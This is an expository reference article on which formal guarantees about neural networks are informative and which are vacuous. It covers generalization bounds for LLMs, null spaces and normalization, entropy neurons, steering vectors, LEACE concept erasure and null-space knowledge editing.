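# Which structural guarantees about neural networks are informative and which are vacuous

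## What a structural guarantee is and when it is vacuous

A structural guarantee is a formal statement about a neural network's weights, architecture or internal activations that supports a conclusion about how the network behaves. Typical guarantees are that a layer's output does not depend on certain directions of its input, that the network's output cannot change faster than some rate, or that a small part of the network accounts for a given behaviour. Many such statements are true but vacuous, meaning that they add nothing to what was already known, as with the statement "This model's accuracy is at least 0%".

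Part of the interest in these guarantees comes from AI safety, because a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, name formally verified proofs as one approach to making powerful AI systems safe and reliable.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another through a sequence of steps called layers. The basic layer multiplies its input vector by a table of numbers, the weight matrix, and adds a fixed vector, the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases, together called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The numbers between layers are called activations. A stack of matrix multiplications is equivalent to a single one, so designers put a nonlinear function between layers. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified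 linear unit), which replaces every negative entry with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A network small enough to check by hand is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The network has one input, two hidden ReLU units with weights 1 and 1 and biases 0 and −1, and an output layer with weights 1 and −1. For x below 0, both ReLUs give 0, so f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first ReLU is active, so f(x) = x. Above 1, both are active, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The graph is a ramp, and the output always lies between 0 and 1.

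Language models are mostly transformers, which have a few more parts. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each position in the text it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Some layers are ordinary ones with ReLU or a smoother relative of it. Others consist of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. Gross and colleagues study transformers with a single attention head and no ReLU, and there the whole computation fits in four lines:

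- h₀ = xE + P
- α = h₀QKᵀh₀ᵀ / √d
- h₁ = softmax(α)·h₀VO + h₀
- logits = (last row of h₁)·U

In the first line, the embedding matrix E supplies a vector for each token in x, and P adds a vector for its position, giving the initial residual stream. Q and K then give each pair of positions a score, scaled by the vector length d. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, with later positions masked out. V and O determine what the head copies from the positions with high weight, and the final "+ h₀" adds the head's output to the old residual stream. Finally, the unembedding matrix U converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the token with the highest logit is the model's prediction.

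Full-size transformers also contain normalization steps. The usual kind subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned scale factors. Doubling the input vector leaves the result practically unchanged. Because the divisor depends on every entry, normalization is not a matrix multiplication, so a theorem about a chain of matrices does not automatically apply to a network that has it.

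### The form of a guarantee

A complete guarantee specifies a network, or a class such as "every network with this architecture". It also specifies whether it holds for all inputs, for inputs in a region around some point, or on average over a probability distribution. Finally, it gives a number for a specific quantity, such as accuracy or the change in a logit.

Gross and colleagues state each guarantee as a lower bound b on a model's expected score over a distribution of inputs and labels. In their experiments the inputs are all sequences of four integers from 0 to 63, each equally likely. The score is 1 when the model outputs the largest of the four and 0 otherwise, so b is a lower bound on accuracy. Two proofs are always available. The null proof requires no computation and gives b = 0. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact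 accuracy. The interesting proofs, including the compact proofs that the paper studies, lie between these two.

Suppose we already know that the output of the ramp f lies between 0 and 1. Proving that f(x) is at most 0.2 for every x up to 0.2 is informative, because it excludes four fifths of the possible outputs for infinitely many inputs. Proving that f(x) lies between −9 and 10 for every x between 0 and 10 is vacuous, because it excludes no output that was still possible. The proof is correct: on that interval, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 10 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 9, and subtracting the ranges gives the bounds. But the subtraction treats the two ReLUs as if they varied independently, when ReLU(x) reaches 10 only where ReLU(x − 1) equals 9, and the two terms nearly cancel.

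### Where the word "vacuous" comes from

The word comes from statistical learning theory, and in particular from generalization bounds. Such a bound is an upper limit on a model's error on new data, computed from its training data. Most have the shape

error on new data ≤ error on training data + complexity penalty,

and hold with high probability over the draw of the training data. An error rate cannot exceed 100%. When the right-hand side does, the inequality is true and empty.

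Bounds for neural networks were long usually vacuous. One classical penalty uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters, so the bound is vacuous unless there are more examples than parameters. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, give an example using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so a first layer of only 72 units already has 56,448 weights, more than the 55,000 training images. They also tried a weight-norm bound, which depends on the size of the weights, and it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports a weight-norm bound of 3.8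 × 10²¹ percent for an image classifier with a measured error of 5.84%.

Dziugaite and Roy got below 100% with a method called PAC-Bayes. It replaces the single trained network by a probability distribution Q over weights, here a Gaussian cloud that starts around the trained weights. Before looking at the data one also fixes a reference distribution P, which they centred on the random weights from which training started. In its simpler form the bound for m training examples is

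error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. They then used gradient descent to find the Q with the lowest bound. If the trained weights sit inside a wide region of almost equally good networks, Q can be broad, and the divergence stays small.

On a two-class version of MNIST, the bounds were between 16% and 22% for networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, whose error on held-out images was about 3%. Dziugaite and Roy's control run on random labels, where there is nothing to generalize, makes the result more convincing. The divergence rose from about 5,000 to 201,131, so the penalty alone is √(201,131 / 109,998), about 1.35, or 135%. However, the guarantee covers a network that redraws its weights from Q at every use, not the trained network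 itself.

### The current state for large language models

Recent bounds for language models mostly rest on compression. If someone can describe a model in L bits, with a code fixed in advance, the penalty grows roughly with the square root of L/n, the number of bits per independent training example.

This requirement is harsh when applied to whole documents, because modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), the first non-vacuous bounds, from 2024, required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which badly hurt their performance. The 2025 paper instead bounds the average loss per token, in nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,000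 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats, so a bound above 11 is vacuous. In the paper's worked estimate, the training loss is about 2 nats and the bound adds about 1.8, for a total of 3.8. That is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 45 tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss. The bound improved with model size in the Pythia family of open models.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) tightens these bounds with a code whose length does not depend on the parameter count. A student network generates candidate batches of text, and a stronger teacher network selects which ones the student trains on. The code records only those selections, and anyone with the same random seed can use them to rebuild the student. For models trained at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the code takes around one bit per parameter. The resulting bound is tighter than the one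 from 4-bit weights, even assuming that rounding to 4 bits does no damage.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a task, gives much tighter bounds, because only the change to the weights has to be described. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) fine-tunes safety judges, models that label another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. In its smallest configuration, the method encodes the update to an eight-billion-parameter judge in 80 bits. On a benchmark with about 300,000 labelled examples, the certified error across five judges ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, needs between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the same benchmark, and its error bound is 100%. The smaller update raised measured error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. *Non-vacuous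 Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) certifies an accuracy within 6–11% of the measured accuracy for a four-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning in all four domains.

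Most of these bounds apply to a compressed version of the model, not the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an earlier bound for LLaMA 2 holds for a version with 2-bit weights, not the model Meta released. Qiu and colleagues likewise certify the student, not its teacher. Bazinet and colleagues bound the original model's error by certifying a simpler surrogate, counting how often the two models disagree on fresh unlabelled data, and adding a bound on the disagreement rate to the surrogate's error bound. For the original image classifier, which has 5.84% error, their best bound is 17.36%.

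### What a generalization bound leaves out

A compression bound depends on a network's internals only through the length of a code. Two networks with equal training error and equally long codes get the same bound, even if they compute their answers in entirely different ways. The bound also covers only average error, so a network with a certified error of 17% could still fail on every input of some rare and important type. Finally, the bound applies only to a particular data distribution, so Lamb and colleagues require a new calculation whenever the monitored model, its system prompt or the mix of user prompts changes.

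In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) tried to use a model's internals in a generalization bound. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The bound's penalty term depends on how many of the m dictionary features ever become active. If that number is P, the penalty grows with P·log(em/P), roughly the number of bits needed to list the active features. In tests on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound beat random guessing with as few as about 50,000 evaluation samples. They concede that a plain statistical bound from held-out data would be tighter, but defend theirs for its structural insight.

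### Five questions

The history of generalization bounds suggests most of the questions one should ask about any structural guarantee. The five questions below were written for this reference and are not an established standard.

1. Do the hypotheses hold for the trained model? A theorem about networks without normalization, or about weights rounded to 2 bits, may not apply to the network that people use.
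2. Does the number beat the trivial value? The trivial value depends on the task. With very strong regularization Dziugaite and Roy got their weight-size bound below 100%, but guessing between two classes already gives 50%, so they called the result trivial.
3. Would the statement fail for an untrained or different network? "f is continuous" holds for every ReLU network and so cannot explain anything particular about f. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask something similar of explanations in interpretability research: they should yield testable predictions, and should be hard to modify without losing accuracy or simplicity.
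4. Does it concern behaviour on inputs that occur? If x never exceeds 0.5 in use, a theorem about f above 1 is idle.
5. Is it cheaper than checking those inputs directly? For a small finite set of inputs one can simply run the network on all of them. For the infinitely many x below 0.2 one cannot.

A statement can pass some of these tests and fail others. The range from −9 to 10 for f fails the numerical test, but it is specific, because the network 20·ReLU(x) violates it. Dziugaite and Roy's bound beats guessing, and it becomes vacuous for a network trained on random labels, as it should. Testing on 10,000 held-out images gives a much tighter estimate of error with far less computation, but Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain why trained networks generalize, which a held-out set cannot do.

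## Directions that a layer ignores

The matrix W = (1 1) maps the pair (x₁, x₂) to the sum x₁ + x₂, so it gives 7 for both (3, 4) and (5, 2). These inputs differ by v = (2, −2), and Wv = 0. The vectors that W maps to zero make up its null space, and the simplest structural guarantee about a network is based on them.

Suppose that a layer computes g(Wx), where g can be any function, however nonlinear. If Wv = 0, then

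g(W(x + v)) = g(Wx + Wv) = g(Wx).

Adding v to x does not change this layer's output, for any x and any length of v. Some methods for erasing or editing knowledge stored in a model rely on this identity. The identity is exact and takes one line to prove, but it covers only one layer.

### From one layer to the whole network

In a transformer's residual stream, a layer turns x into x + g(Wx). If Wv = 0, it turns x + v into x + v + g(Wx). The layer's own contribution stays the same, but the skip connection (the path that carries x past the layer) takes v to the next layer. *GRRR* (2026), a study of how post-training changes a language model's weights, includes the same caveat that a feature in one layer's null space adds nothing there, but other layers may process it.

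To leave the logits unchanged, v must lie in the null space of every later matrix applied to the residual stream. These are the query, key and value matrices of the later attention heads, the input matrices of the later MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), and the unembedding. Stacking these matrices gives one tall matrix whose null space is the intersection of their null spaces, so adding a matrix can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it.

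Normalization causes a different problem, because it lets a vector in the null space of a weight matrix W change the output of W. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and does not subtract the mean. For example, if x = (1, 0), v = (0, √3) and W = (1 0), then Wv = 0. The root mean square is about 0.71 for x and 1.41 for x + v, so after normalization the output of W is about 1.41 for x and half that, 0.71, for x + v. In general, adding a vector in the null space of W before normalization multiplies every entry of the output by the same factor, the old root mean square divided by the new one.

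Hewitt's undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the additive residual stream does not make such effects easy to track. The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, but adding v at one layer changes all the later terms of the sum nonlinearly. The note also points out that a network without skip connections is a sum in the same sense, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the earlier ones. Any network is linear in this sense, so the property guarantees nothing about a particular one.

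### Counting dimensions

A matrix applied to d-dimensional vectors ignores exactly d − r independent directions, where r is its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. The rank cannot exceed the number of rows, so a matrix with m rows ignores at least d − m directions. The following minimums are for a residual stream of width 4,096 and attention heads of size 128.

| Reader | Rows | Ignored directions, at least |
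|---|---|---|
| Value matrix of one head | 128 | 3,968 |
| Query, key and value matrices of one head | 384 | 3,712 |
| Value matrices of 32 heads | 4,096 | 0 |
| MLP input matrix of four times the width | 16,384 | 0 |

In a layer with 32 heads, each head's value matrix must ignore about 97% of the directions. This percentage follows from the shape of the matrix and would be the same before training. Which directions the head ignores depends on training, and knowing them can be informative, for example about what the head cannot copy. The 32 heads together may ignore no directions. An MLP input matrix of full rank has only the zero vector in its null space, so a theorem about the directions it ignores is vacuous.

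Hewitt's note points out that the claim that anything outside the span of an MLP's weight matrix cannot affect the output is vacuous if the matrix has rank d, because no input then lies outside the span. The note calls this matrix W₂, but in its own formula W₁ is applied to the input and W₂ produces the output, so the remark should be about W₁.

A guarantee for one head also applies only to its current weights. According to *GRRR*, post-training can make a rectangular matrix sensitive to directions that the pretrained matrix ignored.

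Two kinds of shift are exact exceptions and have no effect on the output of the whole network. If every later component that reads the residual stream first applies LayerNorm (the usual, mean-subtracting normalization), adding the same number to all entries of the stream doesn't change the logits. This removes only one direction out of 4,096, and models with RMSNorm, such as Llama and Qwen, lack even that one. Adding the same number c to every logit also doesn't change the softmax's output, because it multiplies every exponential by eᶜ, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, remove both components from the weights before analysing a model. Both exceptions also hold for an untrained network, so they give no information about what a model has learned.

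### Approximate null spaces and entropy neurons

Trained matrices rarely map a direction exactly to zero, but they may shrink it a great deal. The singular value decomposition of a matrix W measures this shrinkage. It gives perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1, and the singular value σᵢ is the length of Wvᵢ. Directions with σᵢ = 0 belong to the null space, and researchers call those with very small σᵢ an effective null space.

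Stolfo and colleagues found an approximate null space in the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small. The matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, so its shape does not force it to ignore any direction. But its singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions with hardly any direct effect on the logits. The size of the null space seems to depend on how the model is trained. The team compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differ only in dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, and reported a larger null space in the version with dropout.

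Some neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 write almost exclusively into these directions. Their output weights are unusually large even though training penalizes large weights, which suggests that they do something useful. When such a neuron adds a long vector in the effective null space, it increases the divisor in the final LayerNorm, which shrinks all the logits together. If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving both logits keeps it in first place but lowers its probability to 73%. These neurons are called entropy neurons because they mainly change the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the probability is spread over tokens.

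To test this mechanism, the team replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, first normally and then with the LayerNorm divisor frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Rescaling accounts for around 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only around 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Apart from rescaling, a last-layer neuron can affect the logits only directly through the unembedding, so much of what these neurons write in Pythia and Gemma reaches the logits directly.

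When GPT-2 Small processes text in which a passage repeats, it becomes very confident about the next token. Capping one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence cut the entropy of the model's predictions during the repeat by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which limits the loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

Other work has found more uses for these directions:

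- Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked at sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that align with the last ten singular directions of the unembedding. Removing some of these features changed the output entropy much more than removing random ones, and the effect shrank when they froze the RMSNorm divisor.
- In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), disabling entropy neurons changed whether a model answered from its prompt or from what it had memorized, more often than disabling random neurons did.
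- Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) found that signals in the tail of the unembedding's spectrum are essential for attention sinks, in which heads put most of their weight on the first token. The unembedding hardly reads these signals, but attention heads depend on them.

Stolfo and colleagues define the "effective null space" as the space spanned by the bottom k singular directions, with k = 12 for GPT-2 Small and k = 40 for LLaMA2 7B. Every matrix has such a space, even one that ignores no direction. The GPT-2 result is informative because the singular values drop sharply.

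### Small changes in the logits, large changes in the prediction

Even with the normalization held fixed, a small singular value doesn't by itself guarantee that the top token stays the same. Moving the normalized vector a distance s along vᵢ moves the logits a distance of exactly σᵢs, so the gap between any two logits changes by at most √2·σᵢs. This bound guarantees that the top token stays the same only if it leads by more than √2·σᵢs.

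Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied ten open models: seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Xu sorted the singular directions of each model's unembedding by singular value into twenty bands of equal size, so the bottom band holds the smallest 5%. For each of 1,024 documents, Xu replaced the final vector's component in a band with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with that of changes of the same length in random subspaces.

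Two quantities describe each change. Write δℓₜ for the change in the logit of token t, after subtracting the average change over the vocabulary, and pₜ for the token's original probability. The logit distance is

D = Σₜ δℓₜ²,

and the Fisher term is

F = ½ Σₜ pₜ (δℓₜ − m)², where m = Σₜ pₜ δℓₜ.

For small changes, F approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. Both can also be written as sums over pairs of tokens, for a vocabulary of V tokens:

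- D = (1/V) Σ (δℓₜ − δℓᵤ)²
- 2F = Σ pₜpᵤ (δℓₜ − δℓᵤ)²

The logit distance gives every pair of tokens the same weight, and nearly all pairs include an implausible token. The Fisher term weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so it depends almost entirely on the few plausible tokens.

In Xu's example, the prediction for "She poured the milk into the ___" is split evenly between "cup" and "glass". If the logit of "cup" rises by ε and that of "glass" falls by ε, the changes average to zero, so D = ε² + ε² = 2ε². The weighted mean m is also zero, so F = ½(½ε² + ½ε²) = ε²/2. With ε = 1, the split goes from 50–50 to 88–12. Applying the same changes to two very improbable tokens also gives D = 2ε², but F is close to 0. Raising "cup" and "glass" together by ε gives F = 0, because their odds relative to each other stay the same, although D is still almost 2ε².

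In all ten models, changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes of equal length, with D between 9% and 29% of the random value. But they changed the prediction several times as much as random changes did, for example 3.5 and 4.1 times as much in the two Qwen models. They changed the most probable token in 25–48% of documents, compared with 10–29% for random changes.

Xu's consequence spectrum shows where along the spectrum this happens. For each band, it gives F/D relative to the same ratio for random changes. F/D stays within about a factor of two of the random ratio over most bands, then rises steeply over the last few. In one set of runs, the relative value in the bottom band was between 12 and 38. For a single direction the singular value cancels out of F/D, so small singular values alone don't explain the rise. The rise occurs because the difference between the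 two leading candidates lies in the bottom band far more than the difference between two arbitrary tokens does. Much of this excess is common to all frequent tokens, and the particular context adds a smaller part.

In the median document, the bottom-band change raised the loss about as much as a random change did. The tenth of documents with the largest excess over the random change accounted for most of the total excess. In nine of the ten models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as the bottom-band change did, because it moves the logits much further.

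These results do not contradict the ones on entropy neurons. Xu's models do not include GPT-2, and a dozen directions out of 768 are less than 2% of the total, while Xu's bottom band covers 5%. That band is also far from a null space, since its mean squared singular value is 31–41% of the average over all directions. Xu held the divisor of the final normalization fixed, which isolates a direct route to the prediction that exists alongside the route through rescaling.

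The effect of removing a direction also depends on how much activation lies along it. In eight of the ten models, the bottom-band component that Xu replaced had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of a component in a random subspace of equal size. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it without matching lengths moved the logits slightly more than a random removal did, even though the unembedding amplifies these directions less. Choosing which directions to discard by singular value alone ignores this difference, and cutting the 20% with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than cutting random directions.

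### Massive activations

In most transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These massive activations persist through nearly all layers, although any later layer could subtract them. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, propose that later layers write to these coordinates but hardly read them.

They trained four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, each with between 5 and 10 massive coordinates. For a matrix A that reads the residual stream, their score for coordinate k is

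blindness = 1/(1 + r),

where r is the squared weight with which A reads coordinate k, divided by the average over all coordinates. A coordinate that A reads like any other scores 0.5, and one that A does not read at all scores 1. For the matrices that write to the residual stream, the massive coordinates scored about 0.5. For the value matrices, the median score in each coordinate's most blind layer was between 0.70 and 0.78. Nearly every massive coordinate scored higher than nearly every other coordinate, so the pattern is clear.

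However, the value matrices only partly ignore massive coordinates. Scores of 0.70 and 0.78 correspond to r = 0.43 and r = 0.28, so even in the layer that ignores these coordinates most, the matrices give them 28–43% of the usual squared weight, or between half and two thirds of the usual weight. A coordinate with a hundred times the typical value would still contribute more than fifty times as much as a typical one. These scores therefore do not support a guarantee that the value matrices ignore massive activations, which the paper describes as lying in the "read-null space".

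The paper's interventions also show that a guarantee about one matrix may achieve little. In one variant of the 1.28-billion-parameter model, the team kept the combined value matrix orthogonal throughout training. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so it has no null space, exact or approximate. The largest activation fell only from about 2,270 to 2,120, and the query and MLP matrices still partly ignored the massive coordinates. When the team instead made the MLP input matrices orthogonal and froze them, the largest activation fell to 681, but massive activations still appeared and the attention matrices still partly ignored the massive coordinates. These models are small by current standards, and the team trained each on only five billion tokens.

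### Is most of activation space inert?

To steer a model, researchers add a vector to the residual stream at some layer, for example to make the model's answers more formal. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that we cannot tell from a model's behaviour which vector is the "right" one, because 86–94% of activation space has no effect on the output.

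The proposition applies the null-space argument to all remaining layers at once. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations at the steered layer. For small steering strengths α, adding αv to those activations changes the logits by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to the steering vector v leaves its effect unchanged to first order, so infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect.

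The proposition is correct if J has a null space, but J may not have one. J has one row per token of the vocabulary and one column per dimension of the residual stream, so its shape does not guarantee a null space. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ must lie in its null space for every prompt. For example, just before the final normalization, lengthening the activation vector x has almost no effect on the logits, so x is a null direction. But x differs between prompts, so these null directions need not coincide.

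The 86–94% figure comes from a separate measurement on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts, computed the covariance matrix of the activations at three layers, and counted its singular values above 0.01. They found 57 to 63 for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen, and treated all other dimensions as inert. This estimate has several problems.

The printed fractions do not match the paper's formula, (d − rank)/d. With the stated widths of 4,096 and 2,048, the formula gives 98–99% for Llama and 93–94% for Qwen. All six printed values equal 1 − rank/1,000, as if both models had a width of 1,000. This error makes the claim look weaker than it would with the correct values.

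The other problems are more serious. A covariance matrix shows the directions in which activations vary, but the claim is about the directions that later layers ignore. A model may respond strongly to a change in a direction along which its activations don't vary on the sampled prompts. If each prompt supplied one vector, as the paper's setup suggests, the covariance matrix from 200 prompts has rank at most 199. At least 95% of dimensions would then count as inert in any network as wide as Llama, and at least 90% in any network as wide as Qwen, even if the network were untrained. The threshold of 0.01 is also absolute, so multiplying all activations by a constant would change the count. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between their estimate and the null space of J.

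The behavioural evidence is weaker than the claim requires. Adding random vectors at right angles to v barely changed classifier scores of the steered text for traits such as formality and politeness. But the added vectors had length 1, so this was a weak test if v is much longer than that. In another test, two steering vectors for sentiment in Llama pointed in largely opposite directions (their cosine was −0.54) and led to similar sentiment scores. Both vectors may contain the same effective component, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed them much.

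The paper's measurements of the logits are evidence against inertness. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far steering with v moved the logits, then how much further they moved after adding a perpendicular vector of the same length. The perpendicular vector moved the logits 54–105% as far as steering had. Many different vectors may well have similar effects on a coarse trait score, but a direction that shifts the logits this far is not inert. One could estimate the share of inert directions directly by computing J on many prompts, stacking the results, and counting the singular values too small to matter for the prediction.

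## Erasing or editing within a subspace

Training, or the shape of a matrix, determines which directions a layer ignores. Researchers can also impose this kind of guarantee by removing a direction from a network's activations, or by restricting a weight update to directions that the network's existing knowledge does not use. The guarantee then holds by construction, but it is uncertain how much of the network's behaviour it covers.

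### Concept erasure

Suppose that a classifier predicts people's professions from vector representations of their biographies, and its designers do not want it to use gender. Concept erasure changes the vectors so that gender can no longer be read from them. *LEACE* (2023), named after its method, least-squares concept erasure, gives an exact criterion for linear classifiers, whose outputs are weighted sums of the vector's coordinates plus a constant. For a representation X and a class label Z, the following statements are equivalent:

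- No linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is convex.
- The mean of X is the same in every class.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.

If all classes have the same mean and the loss is convex, a linear classifier does no better than a constant guess. Its average loss on each class is at least its loss at the class mean (Jensen's inequality). Its output is the same at every class mean, so always guessing that output would do at least as well.

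A linear map achieves this exactly when its null space contains the columns of Σ, the matrix of covariances between X and Z. Many maps qualify, and LEACE uses the one that moves the data least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − A⁺ΠA(x − μ).

μ is the mean of X, and A whitens the data, so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Π projects onto the column space of AΣ, the part that correlates with the concept, and A⁺ reverses the whitening. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one whitened direction for a concept with two values. Moving X the least does not necessarily change predictions the least, since changes of equal length can differ several-fold in their effect, as Xu found for the unembedding.

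A nonlinear classifier can sometimes recover a concept after LEACE has erased it. Suppose group A consists of the points (1, 1) and (1, −1), and group B of (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), all equally likely. Only the first coordinate correlates with the group, so LEACE sets it to zero. This leaves group A at (0, ±1) and group B at (0, ±3). Both groups have mean zero, so the guarantee holds, but the rule "B if |x₂| > 2" is always right. One ReLU layer can compute |x₂| as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂), after which a linear classifier can separate the groups again.

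Even for linear classifiers, the theorem covers convex losses but not accuracy. In the example, the linear rule "B if x₂ > 2" classifies three of the four points correctly, while a constant guess classifies two correctly. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because a constant prediction minimizes its loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. If one group always scores 0 and the other scores 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, the means are equal but the AUROC is 75%.

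*LEACE* tested the method on biographies represented by the last layer of BERT, an older language model. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of profession prediction fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158, although this classifier was also linear. This is consistent with the theorem, because erasure equalizes the means of women and men over all biographies, whereas the gap compares women and men within each profession, where the means can still differ.

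Later layers also need erasers, but erasers fitted separately on the original network may fail when applied together, because changing the activations at one layer changes their distribution at all later layers. The paper's "concept scrubbing" therefore fits them in order, passing the erased activations on to the next layer each time. Scrubbing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The paper concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. In Pythia 12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. This suggests that scrubbing disrupts more than grammatical information.

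Erasing part-of-speech information at a single layer of BERT changed predictions only mildly up to layer 8 and most at layer 11. The paper infers that the concept matters mainly at layer 11. Alternatively, the layers after an early erasure may rebuild the concept from nonlinear traces, as the ReLU layer does in the example.

Nonlinear erasure is much harder. Erasers fitted against one family of nonlinear classifiers generalize poorly to others, and the paper conjectures that stopping every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. The theorem establishes only that linear classifiers cannot reduce a convex loss on data with the covariances used to fit the eraser. It does not establish the hoped-for result that a model can no longer use the concept.

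### Editing knowledge in a null space

Knowledge editing changes single facts in a model without retraining it. A common approach treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table. The key k is the vector of hidden activations that a subject and a relation produce (say, "the Eiffel Tower" and "is located in"), and the value v = Wk encodes the answer. An edit replaces W with W + Δ so that some keys give new values, but Δ may also change the values of other keys.

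To prevent this, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, require that ΔK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are the keys to protect. Then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀,

so every protected key keeps its value, as does every linear combination of protected keys. The equation says nothing about keys outside their span.

Since no one can list everything a model knows, Fang and colleagues compute K₀ from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, then find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the keys' squared components along its eigenvector, so it is zero only if no key has any component in that direction, which is rare with this many keys. According to *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026), K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so its null space contains only the zero vector. The only update with ΔK₀ = 0 is then Δ = 0, and the exact guarantee is vacuous because no actual edit can satisfy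 it.

In practice, AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. If P projects onto their eigenvectors, the update is ΔP, and a weaker guarantee follows:

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ 0.01 · ‖ΔP‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The protected values may therefore change, and the limit loosens as edits accumulate and the total update grows. Liu and colleagues measured the change in LLaMA3-8B over 2,000 edits. It grew steadily and often exceeded the change under MEMIT, an older method that merely penalizes changes to the protected values.

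The threshold also removes most of the constraint. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few dozen directions in Llama-3-8B exceed it, so P is almost the identity matrix and leaves most updates nearly unchanged. Switching P off hardly affected the edits' success or side effects. The strength of the penalty on update size mattered much more. Lowering the threshold so that P removed more directions reduced the side effects but made the edits fail more often, because storing new facts requires some of the same directions.

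Fang and colleagues, by contrast, report that adding the projection to three other editing methods improved those methods' editing scores by 28% on average. The two results do not directly conflict, because Yang and colleagues tested the projection only within AlphaEdit, which has its own penalty on the update.

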